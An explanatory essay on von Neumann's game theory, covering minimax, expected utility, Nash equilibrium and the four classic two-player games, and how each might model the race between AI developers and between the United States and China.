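# Von Neumann's game theory and the strategic contest among AI developers and states

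## What a game is: players, strategies and payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, such as how fast to develop artificial intelligence. A company planning its next system must choose how long to test it, and what the company gains from that choice depends on whether a rival spends the same time or less. The rival faces the same problem, and so do two governments deciding how hard to push their own AI industries. In this debate, racing means developing AI as fast as possible, and pacing means holding development back so that safety work keeps up. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) notes that rational players can produce an outcome none of them intended, which is relevant to both racing and pacing.

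Game theory goes back to the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957). In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928), he proved the minimax theorem, which shows how each side should play when one side's gain is the other's loss. He then published nothing on games for 16 years, according to *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, a study of the theorem's origins. He returned to the subject with the economist Oskar Morgenstern to put economics on a new footing. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they held that the typical problems of economic life are "strictly identical with the mathematical notions of suitable games of strategy". They wrote that nobody could yet say scientifically how to stabilise employment or raise the national income, and they wanted exact results on small problems before anyone tried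 the large ones. Military strategists later applied the tools to war and deterrence.

### The parts of a game

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used Robinson Crusoe to explain what was new about their theory. Alone on his island, Crusoe controls everything that affects his welfare except things like the weather, which follows statistical laws he can allow for. He has an ordinary problem of finding a maximum. A person who trades with others controls only some of what matters to him, and he cannot allow for other people's choices the way Crusoe allows for the weather, because they are reasoning too, partly about him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the result "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". An AI company faces both kinds of problem. It can estimate from past failure rates how many of its processors will break down next month, but it cannot estimate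 a rival's release date that way, since the rival may bring the date forward on learning of the company's own plans.

A *player* is anyone whose choices affect the result and who cares about it. A *strategy* is a complete set of rules that tells a player what to do in every situation. For example, a developer's strategy might be to pace while its rival paces, and to race from the day the rival starts a larger training run. "Pace" alone is a strategy only if the player will pace whatever happens. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted that the rules must also cover situations in which other players behave irrationally. Otherwise, a player who behaved irrationally might profit at the expense of those who followed the rules. A *payoff* is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, and a *payoff matrix* is a table of the payoffs for every combination of strategies.

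In this small game with invented payoffs, two AI developers each choose once between racing and pacing. The Leader is ahead and the Follower is behind. The first number in each cell is the Leader's payoff and the second is the Follower's.

| | Follower races | Follower paces |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader races** | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Leader paces** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If both race (top left), the Leader gets 2 and the Follower gets 0, because the Follower spends heavily and still comes second. If the Leader races and the Follower paces (top right), the Leader gets 4, and the Follower saves its money and gets 1. If the Leader paces and the Follower races, the Follower overtakes the Leader and gets 4, while the Leader gets 1. If both pace, each gets 3.

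In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Two companies bidding for a fixed stock of chips play such a game if they value the chips equally. The game between the Leader and the Follower is not zero-sum, because both would be better off if both paced than if both raced.

A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the other players do. Racing is dominant for the Leader here because it brings 2 rather than 1 if the Follower races, and 4 rather than 3 if the Follower paces. The Follower has no dominant strategy. It does better by racing if the Leader paces (4 rather than 3) and by pacing if the Leader races (1 rather than 0). But the Follower also knows the Leader's payoffs, so it can work out that the Leader will race, and it therefore paces.

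That pair of strategies, with the Leader racing and the Follower pacing, is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The idea comes not from von Neumann but from John Nash, then a graduate student at Princeton. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) says that one set of strategies "counters" another when each player's strategy in the first is the best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set that counters itself. In the table, if both developers are pacing, each one's best reply is to race, so the counter to (pace, pace) is (race, race). The counter to (race, race) is (race, pace), because the Follower does better to save its money when the Leader races. The counter to (race, pace) is (race, pace) again, so that pair is an equilibrium.

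Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, define an equilibrium as a set of strategies that no player would want to reconsider if all players announced their strategies at the same moment. They also read it as an agreement that needs no outside enforcer, because each party wants to keep it as long as the others do. This second reading matters for AI because no court stands above the United States and China. A self-enforcing agreement is not necessarily a good one, however. The Follower in the table would much prefer that both paced, but it cannot bring that about alone.

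Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use *mixed strategies*, which choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as a tax inspector does when picking firms to audit by lot. For two-player zero-sum games, his result is equivalent to von Neumann's 1928 theorem, and each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Other games may have several equilibria with very different payoffs, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had analysed games of many players through the coalitions that players might form, whereas *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each player acts alone, without communication. Holt and Roth report that von Neumann's reaction was polite but not enthusiastic.

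### Where the numbers come from

In the table, only the order of the payoffs mattered. If every 4 were changed to 400, the Leader would still race. When chance is involved, the sizes of the numbers matter too, so we need to define what a payoff of 400 means. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to do this that only requires the player to choose between gambles, not to say how strongly he prefers one thing to another.

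In their example, a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. He can choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that will hold either tea or milk, depending on a coin toss. If he takes the coffee, he values it closer to tea than to milk. His choices at other odds can be used to measure the value of coffee. If he finds the coffee exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of milk, coffee is worth 0.7 on a scale where milk is 0 and tea is 1.

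For the method to give consistent numbers, his preferences must satisfy certain axioms. He can compare any two prospects (completeness). If he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C (transitivity). If he prefers A to B, he also prefers a gamble between A and B to B for certain. However good or bad an outcome is, its influence can be made as weak as one likes by making its probability small enough (continuity). And he judges a gamble by the final odds, so a lottery whose prize is a ticket for a second lottery is worth the same to him as a single lottery with the probabilities multiplied out.

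From these conditions von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a payoff scale U (they spoke of "utility") with a convenient property. For a gamble that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise,

U(gamble) = p × U(X) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

A player who satisfies the axioms therefore prefers whichever gamble has the higher average payoff, which economists call its *expected utility*. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Payoffs can include concern for others, so if a government cares about lives abroad, its payoffs already reflect that.

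Now take a government that ranks three outcomes. Best is that its own developers win the AI race safely, next that the lead stays shared between countries, and worst a catastrophe that kills much of its population. Suppose it would be indifferent between a shared lead for certain and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Put the shared lead at 0 and victory at 100. The value C of catastrophe then follows from 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × C = 0, which gives C = −9,900. If its advisers now report that racing would bring victory with probability 97 per cent and catastrophe with probability 3 per cent, the expected payoff of racing is

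0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 9,900 = 97 − 297 = −200.

That is worse than 0, so the government keeps the shared lead, even though racing would turn out well 97 times in 100.

A second government has the same ranking and the same advisers but would accept a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe for the prize. By the same arithmetic, its C is −900 and racing is worth 97 − 27 = 70, so it races. The two governments agree on every fact and on the order of the outcomes, but they choose differently because their values of C differ. Any model that weighs winning against disaster depends on this value, so a modeller who picks a round figure for it has largely determined the conclusion.

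So far the government could avoid the risk by not racing. Now suppose that a rival will race regardless, and that the government assigns a payoff of −50 to a safe victory by the rival. If the government paces, the rival wins safely with probability 97 per cent and catastrophe comes with probability 3 per cent, so the government's expected payoff is −48.5 − 297 = −345.5. If it races too, with an even chance of coming first and the total risk still at 3 per cent, its expected payoff is about −273. The cautious government now races, because pacing no longer avoids the risk. With these numbers, pacing becomes the better choice again if a second racer raises the total risk above about 3.7 per cent.

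Such calculations are open to two objections. The first is that the continuity axiom rules out a player who would accept no risk of human extinction, however small, for any prize. Defenders of the axiom can answer that people accept a tiny risk of death for a small gain whenever they cross a road, but a rule for risking one's own life may not carry over to risking everyone's. The second objection, about probability, is harder to meet. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probability to mean frequency in long runs, and there is no long run of attempts to build an AI more capable than people. They noted that one could derive subjective probabilities and payoffs together, and the American statistician Leonard Savage worked out such a theory in 1954. His theory justifies the calculation for a player who has a firm estimate of the probabilities, but two players' estimates may still differ.

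They acknowledged other limits. An individual or an organisation may be unable to say which of two prospects it prefers, and they left open how often that happens. They also assumed that all players know the physical facts of their situation, which is not true of rival AI projects that keep secrets from each other. John Harsanyi later extended Nash's equilibrium to players who are unsure of one another's preferences and options. Holt and Roth note that he shared the 1994 Nobel Prize with Nash and Reinhard Selten for this work. Finally, the method measures each person's preferences on a separate scale with its own zero and unit, so the Leader's 4 in the table is not "more" than the Follower's 3.

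### The players in the AI contest

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The two governments are also players. They can fund, regulate and buy from developers, and restrict exports of the chips that developers depend on. The companies compete for customers, investment, engineers and computing power, while the governments compete for economic strength and for military and intelligence advantage.

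Two larger prizes lie beyond these near-term ones. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Some participants believe that whoever gets there first will hold a lead nobody can close, and this belief raises the payoff they assign to winning, whether or not it is true.

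Most models reduce these many players to two. Treating the United States as one player means assuming that it acts "under a single will", von Neumann and Morgenstern's phrase about Crusoe's economy, even though its companies are also racing one another. They also warned that a three-player game differs in kind from a two-player game, because two of the three players can combine against the third.

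The players share the danger, because an AI system that escapes its developers' control, or helps a terrorist group make a weapon, could kill people in both countries whichever of them built it. A fight over a particular contract or shipment of chips may be close to zero-sum, but the contest as a whole is not if each side would rather lose than suffer such a catastrophe.

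## The minimax theorem: how to play when one side's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player does best by making the other do badly, so a careful player may look for a *maximin strategy*, the one whose worst possible result is least bad. Von Neumann showed in 1928 that when both players can choose at random, the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold that player to. Neither can then expect to do better unless the other makes a mistake.

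### A game with two sites

An attacker can strike one of two sites, and a defender can guard one. Both value the rich site at 3 and the poor site at 1. An attack destroys a site only if it is unguarded. The table gives the attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss.

| | Defender guards rich site | Defender guards poor site |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker strikes rich site** | 0 | 3 |
| **Attacker strikes poor site** | 1 | 0 |

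Suppose first that neither player uses chance. The attacker can guarantee himself only 0, because the defender may guard whichever site the attacker chooses. The defender can hold his loss to 1 by guarding the rich site, whereas guarding the poor one risks a loss of 3. Because these two guarantees differ, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender guards the rich site, the attacker turns to the poor one, so the defender moves his guard there, and the attacker goes back to the rich site.

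Some games have no such gap. The mathematician Bill Casselman describes one in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. Two players each write H or T on a slip of paper. If both write H, the second player pays the first a dollar. If both write T, the first pays the second a dollar. Otherwise no money changes hands. The first player should always write H, because he then cannot lose, and the second should always write T for the same reason. Both could announce their choices beforehand without harm. Mathematicians call such a result a *saddle point*, meaning that the payoff is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column.

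The two-site table has no saddle point, which is why the players need mixed strategies. Let the attacker strike the rich site with probability p. If the defender guards the rich site, the attacker gains 1 each time he strikes the poor one, which gives him 1 − p on average. If the defender guards the poor site, the attacker averages 3p. The attacker must expect the smaller of these two numbers, and since one falls as p grows while the other rises, the smaller is at its largest where they are equal:

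1 − p = 3p, so p = 1/4, and the attacker averages 3/4.

Now let the defender guard the rich site with probability q. An attack on the rich site costs him 3(1 − q) on average and an attack on the poor site costs him q. The larger of the two is at its smallest where

3(1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4, and the defender loses 3/4 on average.

Each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent between his two options. At p = 1/4 the defender loses the same amount on average wherever he puts his guard, and at q = 3/4 the attacker gains the same amount on average wherever he strikes. Both calculations give 3/4, so the gap between 0 and 1 has closed.

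The attacker strikes the more valuable site only one time in four because the defender is usually there. For sites worth a and b, the attacker strikes the first with probability b/(a + b), the defender guards it with probability a/(a + b), and the attacker averages ab/(a + b). If the more valuable site were worth 9 instead of 3, the attacker would strike it only one time in ten, the defender would guard it nine times in ten, and the attacker's average would rise only from 0.75 to 0.9.

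The same method works when protection is partial. In another of Casselman's examples, one side sends out two aircraft and must choose which one carries a cargo worth $400,000, while the enemy can attack only one. An attack succeeds with probability 0.2 against the first aircraft, worth $100,000, and with probability 0.4 against the second, worth $80,000. If the sender always loads the cargo on the first aircraft because it is safer, the enemy will learn to attack that one, and the expected loss will be $100,000. If the sender instead loads the cargo on the second aircraft with probability 17/60, the expected loss falls to about $77,000 whichever aircraft the enemy attacks.

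### The theorem in symbols

Let A be a payoff matrix in which the entry in row i and column j is the amount the row player receives from the column player when they choose i and j. Let x be the list of probabilities with which the row player chooses his rows, and y the column player's list for the columns. The row player's average payoff is then xᵀAy, which is shorthand for multiplying every entry of the matrix by the probability that the players land on it and adding up the results. Von Neumann's theorem is

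max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

On the left, the row player commits to x first, expecting the column player to answer with the y that is worst for the row player. On the right, the column player commits first. Knowing the other player's plan before choosing can never hurt, so the left side cannot be larger than the right. With fixed choices it may well be smaller, as in the two-site game, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. With mixed strategies the two sides are always equal, and the number they share is the *value* of the game.

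The equality shows what a player needs to keep secret. Von Stengel (2022) points out in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* that the opponent may know a player's probabilities as long as he does not know which choice the player has drawn. The attacker could publish the figure of 1/4 and lose nothing, but he would lose a great deal if the defender learned the result of the draw.

The value is an average, so the result of a single attack can differ from it. When both players in the two-site game use their maximin strategies, the attacker gets nothing 6 times in 16, the poor site 9 times in 16 and the rich site once in 16. If the payoffs are derived from the player's choices between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern required, the average is still the right number to use for a game played once, because the payoffs already reflect the player's attitude to risk. If the payoffs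 only count dollars or buildings, a player who could not withstand a bad result may reasonably decide not to rely on the average.

### Why the two numbers always meet

The modern explanation uses *linear programming*, the method of finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to constraints in which no variable is squared or multiplied by another. The attacker wants the largest guarantee u that he can get by choosing p, subject to

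1 − p ≥ u and 3p ≥ u.

Adding three quarters of the first inequality to one quarter of the second cancels the terms in p and leaves 3/4 ≥ u. So no choice of p can guarantee the attacker more than 3/4. Since p = 1/4 guarantees that much, it is the attacker's best choice. The weights used in the sum, 3/4 and 1/4, are the defender's probabilities.

This holds for every zero-sum game. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program that searches for the weights that prove the tightest limit on the original problem. In a zero-sum game, the column player's problem of minimising his worst loss is the dual of the row player's problem of maximising his guarantee. By the duality theorem of linear programming, a program and its dual have the same best value whenever each has a solution that satisfies its constraints. Both programs here have one, because any mixed strategy comes with some guarantee,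 however poor. Their best values are therefore equal, which is the minimax theorem.

Deriving duality from the minimax theorem is harder than deriving the theorem from duality. In October 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality that Dantzig remembered as "eye-popping". Von Neumann conjectured that duality was equivalent to his own theorem. Textbooks often take the equivalence for granted, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) calls it equivalence "in a very strong sense". But Dantzig's standard derivation of 1951 needs an extra assumption, as he acknowledged, and von Stengel shows that this assumption is strong enough to prove duality without any game theory. Later mathematicians have closed the gap, and von Stengel also gives a complete derivation. According to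 *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem to Zero-Sum Games* (2024), von Neumann had supplied part of the answer in 1953, when he turned the problem of assigning people to jobs into a zero-sum game he called hide-and-seek. The easier direction is enough for solving a game, and it lets a computer find the right probabilities for a thousand sites by the same method that gave 1/4 and 3/4 for two.

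### From the proof of 1928 to the proof of 1944

Historian Tinne Hoff Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* examines the original 1928 proof line by line and finds no linear inequalities in it, although later writers had described it in those terms. Von Neumann proved a more general result than he needed, which also covered many nonlinear payoff functions. He reduced the problem to a single variable for each player and then looked for a saddle point.

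For each choice x by the first player, von Neumann took the second player's best replies, and then the first player's best replies to those. He showed that these final replies always form an unbroken interval. As x moves across its range, the interval cannot jump from one side of x to the other, so at some point it must contain x. That x is a best reply to one of the second player's best replies to it, so the two choices form a saddle point.

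Mathematicians now recognise this as an argument about a *fixed point*, a point that a mapping sends to itself. Kjeldsen doubts that von Neumann saw it that way at the time. In a 1937 paper on an economy in which all goods grow at the same rate, he used a fixed-point theorem to show that prices and production could balance. He remarked there that the question was "oddly connected" with his earlier work on games, and he probably wouldn't have found the connection odd if he had known about it since 1928.

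The French mathematician Jean Ville published the first purely algebraic proof in 1938. Morgenstern came across it while browsing in the library of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and he and von Neumann decided to use a similar approach in their book.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 proof starts from what they called the theorem of the alternative for matrices. For any payoff matrix, either the row player has a mixed strategy that averages at least 0 against every column, or the column player has one that holds the row player's average to 0 or less in every row. To prove this, they treated the columns of the matrix as points in space and formed the smallest convex body containing those points and the unit points on the axes. If that body contains the origin, the column player's strategy follows. If it doesn't, some flat surface through the origin has the whole body on one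 side, and that surface gives the row player's strategy.

Subtracting any number w from every payoff and applying the same result again shows that either the row player can guarantee himself w, or the column player can hold him to w. If there were a gap between what the row player can guarantee and what the column player can enforce, neither statement would be true for a w inside it, so there is no gap.

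Émile Borel, a French mathematician who worked on probability, had the idea of mixed strategies before von Neumann. He defined both fixed and mixed strategies in notes on games published from 1921 to 1927. He asked whether a player in a symmetric game can always find a mixture that protects him from losing on average, whatever the opponent does. He showed that such a mixture exists with three strategies and, in 1923, with five, but he expected that it would not always exist with more. By 1926 he treated the question as open. Von Neumann said that he learned of these notes only while correcting the proofs of his own paper. Kjeldsen finds this credible because von Neumann had already presented his results at Göttingen in December 1926 and did nothing to secure priority in Paris until May 1928.

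The dispute began in 1953, when the mathematician Maurice Fréchet had Borel's notes translated into English and named Borel as the founder of the subject. Von Neumann answered that there had been "nothing worth publishing" until someone proved the theorem. Fréchet thought even the theorem was a small matter, because several mathematicians had proved equivalent results on linear inequalities before 1928, so von Neumann had "simply entered an open door". Von Neumann replied that nobody had known the door was there. The history supports him, since he did not mention the connection between the theorem and linear inequalities in print himself until 1937. Borel still has a claim to the concept of a mixed strategy, and von Neumann conceded it.

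### Is minimax too pessimistic?

Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023), who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, studied decision theory at Harvard. In "Theory of the Reluctant Duelist" (1956), which grew out of his undergraduate thesis, he objected that minimax is needlessly pessimistic. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, describe him as almost obsessed with how badly game theory and economics dealt with uncertainty. Casselman reports that Ellsberg found the reasoning behind saddle points unexciting, but adds that the logic is hard to fault.

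In the two-site game, an attacker who plays pessimistically can miss gains that a weak defender offers. Suppose the defender carelessly tosses a coin to decide which site to guard. An attacker who always strikes the rich site averages 1.5, while one who keeps to his maximin strategy averages 0.75, exactly what he would get against a perfect defender. The maximin attacker would do better if the defender left both sites unguarded, but he still averages 0.75 if the defender guards the wrong site too often.

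The objection is stronger for a player who maximises his average payoff, because no belief about his opponent gives him, by itself, a reason to randomise. If the attacker believes that the defender guards the rich site with probability below 3/4, he should always strike it, and if he puts the probability above 3/4, he should always strike the poor site. At exactly 3/4 he has no reason to prefer either site, so he has no reason to strike the rich one with probability 1/4 rather than 1/2.

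The usual reply is that the attacker's estimate may be wrong, or the defender may work out his plan. The maximin strategy gives him 3/4 on average against any opponent who guards one site, even one who knows the strategy. If he always strikes the rich site and the defender works this out, he gets nothing. Tossing a coin to choose the site is a compromise that carries a smaller risk of the same kind. It averages 1 against a defender who also tosses a coin, but only 0.5 against one who notices and always guards the rich site.

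Pessimism is also justified in a zero-sum game because each player's gain is the other's loss. The defender will therefore look for whatever reply makes the attacker's gain smallest. A farmer who plans for the worst possible weather every year, by contrast, is too pessimistic, because nobody chooses the weather to hurt his crop.

So the choice depends on what a player knows about his opponent. A football team with records of a goalkeeper's last two hundred penalties should use them. A government facing a capable foreign intelligence service has fewer such records, and those it has may have been planted to mislead it, so a guaranteed minimum payoff is more attractive. Borel had raised the same issue when he wrote about the better psychologist's advantage in a game. A player who uses his maximin strategy gives up that advantage but also denies it to his opponent.

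### Whether the AI contest fits

Von Neumann's result requires two players, payoffs that both know, and strictly opposed interests. Casselman remarks that few real applications are so strict, and that no one could plausibly measure real payoffs so precisely. The contest over AI fits all three conditions poorly.

The contest among AI developers and states has many more than two players. Von Neumann defined games for any number of players in 1928, but he could prove only for two-player games that best strategies exist. Treating each country as one player does not solve this, because companies in the same country, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, do not choose their release dates jointly. A single company could still work out the worst that all the others together might do to it, but it would then be preparing for joint action by rivals who are also competing with one another.

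The two-site game shows how much a defender can lose by misjudging the payoffs. Suppose the defender believes the rich site is worth 3 and guards it three times in four, but the attacker knows it is actually worth 9 to both sides. The attacker strikes it every time and averages 2.25, whereas a correctly informed defender would have held him to 0.9. Nobody has measured what it would be worth to build AGI a year before a rival. The governments' estimates may differ by a factor of ten or more, and each government has reasons to hide its own.

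The most important condition is that the players' interests are opposed. Their payoffs must always add up to the same number, but that number need not be zero. For example, if two companies compete for a contract that each values at 10, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0. Subtracting 5 from every payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's choices.

No subtraction can make the game zero-sum if both sides would give up the prize to avoid a possible catastrophe, because they then have an interest in common. A shared gain has the same effect. Suppose one developer can give its rival a technique for catching dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Sharing it shifts 1 unit of advantage from the first developer to its rival, but spares each of them 5 units of expected damage from accidents. The first developer comes out 4 ahead and its rival 6 ahead. A strategist who assumes a zero-sum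 game would count the rival's 6 as his own side's loss and withhold the technique. He would also see no point in negotiating, since in a zero-sum game any agreement that helps the rival must hurt his own side.

Someone who sees the contest as a struggle for dominance could answer that governments care only about their relative position, which would make the gift a loss, because the rival gains 2 more than the giver. But a government like that would also be indifferent between peaceful equality and the equal destruction of both countries. That is hard to believe of either Washington or Beijing, however much each wants to be ahead.

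Parts of the contest come close to von Neumann's conditions. When a foreign service tries to steal a finished AI model from one of two data centres and the owner can watch only one closely, the table with 3 and 1 is a reasonable first model. Inspectors who must decide where to look for cheating face a similar problem. In the wider contest, where interests are only partly opposed, a player can still work out a maximin strategy, but his rival no longer has a reason to minimise his payoff. Both may end up with less than they could have had.

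## Games in which both sides can lose

When two players' interests overlap, their game has no single value, and its equilibria may have very different payoffs. The players may also aim for different equilibria and end up with strategies that do not form an equilibrium together, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

Talking also becomes useful, as it never is in a zero-sum game. Players who share an interest may gain by telling each other what they intend, and a player may even gain by giving up some of his options, provided his rival sees him do it.

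Debates on AI use four games in which two sides choose between racing and holding back, whether by pacing or by stopping altogether. The games differ only in how the sides rank four results: racing alone, holding back alone, a mutual race and mutual restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing language models, makes the typical pairings of capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. The fourth game, deadlock, gets less attention than it should.

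In the tables below, 4 is a side's best result and 1 its worst. The first number in each cell is A's.

### Prisoner's dilemma

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A holds back** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between AI developers or states, each side most prefers to race while the other holds back, followed by mutual restraint, a mutual race, and holding back while the other races. The game is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Racing is likewise the dominant strategy for each side, so the only equilibrium is a mutual race, although both sides prefer mutual restraint.

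A promise to hold back achieves nothing here, because each side would race even if it were certain the other would keep its word. The remedy is to change the payoffs. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists ways states do this. A government that buys defensive rather than offensive weapons has less to gain from a surprise attack, and its adversary has less to fear. Publicising an agreement gives each side more to lose by breaking it. Some measures are risky for the state that takes them. Stationing troops on an ally's frontier reassures the ally that it will not face an attack alone, but also makes it easier for the ally to exploit the state that sent them.

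### Stag hunt

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **A holds back** | 1, 3 | 4, 4 |

In a stag hunt, each side's first choice is mutual restraint, ahead of racing alone. The name comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little, but the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Jervis applied the story to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), with disarmament as the stag and weapons as the rabbit.

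In a stag hunt, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria. A side that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to race, so it needs assurance rather than a penalty. But assurance can be hard to get. Jervis points out that a hunter may doubt whether the others understand the situation, can resist a passing rabbit or trust one another. If he voices his doubts, the others become more likely to leave their posts, which gives him more reason to leave his own.

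### Chicken

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A holds back** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and the first to swerve loses face. For AI rivals in a similar contest, racing alone is best and mutual restraint second, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the worst result is now for both to race. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* notes that neither player has a dominant strategy. Each does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the game has two equilibria in fixed choices, each with one side racing and the other holding back.

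Commitment helps a player here. If A visibly makes itself unable to hold back, for example by signing contracts it cannot cancel, B will hold back, because that gives it a payoff of 2 rather than the 1 it would get by racing. If both sides commit to racing at the same time, they get the result both like least. An unenforced agreement that both will hold back is unstable because each side would then prefer to race, but an agreement to toss a coin for the right to race is stable because the loser would only hurt itself by racing too.

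### Deadlock

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **A holds back** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

In deadlock, both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Racing is each side's dominant strategy, so the mutual race is the only equilibrium, and neither side regrets it. No treaty can help, because mutual restraint offers no common gain. Anyone who wants restraint can only try to change what the two sides want or believe. Oye's example is the SALT I arms talks, where American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual deterrence.

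Deadlock is easy to overlook. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Following Wagner, Oye advised analysts to ask first whether the sides in a conflict have any common interest. The advice applies to AI as well, because a government that simply wants to race has good reason to describe its position as a prisoner's dilemma and so put part of the blame on its rival.

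### How one race can become any of the four

Each of the other games differs from the prisoner's dilemma by one swap in the ranking of outcomes. Swapping the top two turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, swapping the middle two gives deadlock, and swapping the bottom two gives chicken. Bruns (2018) maps such swaps and shows that a further one can turn a stag hunt into a game with no conflict.

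Quite small changes in the facts can produce these swaps. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, offers a simple model. If nobody builds a superintelligence, both sides get 0. If only one side races, it wins unless it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. If both race, each has an even chance of getting there first. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90. The game then changes when the risk of catastrophe passes 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, a side that races alone expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, which is better than 0, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so it would rather hold back if its rival does, and the game is a stag hunt.

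The post assumes that the danger is no greater when two sides race than when one develops alone. If a lone developer has time to test and runs a 5 per cent risk, while two competitors run a 30 per cent risk, the game becomes chicken. Deadlock appears when the risk is small and losing is not very bad, as in the last row of this table, where the penalty for losing is only 2.

| Assumptions | Race alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual race | Hold back alone | Game |
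|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% risk | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |
| 5% risk alone, 30% together | 5 | 0 | −27 | −14 | Chicken |
| 2% risk, losing costs 2 | 8 | 0 | 2.1 | −3.8 | Deadlock |

People who disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma may really disagree about the risk of catastrophe or how bad it would be to lose.

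Whether a game is deadlock or a dilemma can also depend on the time horizon. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a player earns 2.4 in a round for unsafe development against a safe rival, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. A single round is deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, both would do better by staying safe, even though unsafe play earns more in every round. A company that looks only at its next quarter could mistake such a dilemma for deadlock.

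The two sides can also rank the outcomes differently. In the earlier game between the Leader and the Follower, the Follower gave way because it had the payoffs of chicken, while the Leader had those of a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states of unequal capability and find conditions under which the state in front instead pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

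### Von Neumann's cautious rule outside zero-sum games

A maximin player compares the worst result of racing with the worst result of holding back. In all four games, both occur when the rival races.

| Game | Worst result of racing | Worst result of holding back | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | Race |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 1 | Race |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | Hold back |
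| Deadlock | 3 | 1 | Race |

Randomising does not improve on any of these choices. In the prisoner's dilemma and in deadlock, the maximin rule picks the dominant strategy, so a better-informed player would do no better. In chicken, two maximin players both hold back and get 3 each, more than the 2 that each was sure of. But each could do better by racing while the other holds back, so their maximin strategies do not form an equilibrium, whereas in a zero-sum game they always would.

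The maximin rule harms both players in the stag hunt. They both race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would give each of them 4 and neither would want to depart from it. Their choice doesn't depend on the value of mutual restraint, so both would still race if it rose from 4 to 4,000.

Unlike an opponent in a zero-sum game, a rival in the stag hunt gains nothing by inflicting the worst outcome on the other side. If A holds back, B gets 4 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. If A still plans for a race, it must be assuming that B will act against its own interests or that B is as afraid as A is. The second assumption may well be correct, in which case each side's fear justifies the other's. Two governments that treat each other as pure enemies can therefore end up in a race that neither side's interests require.

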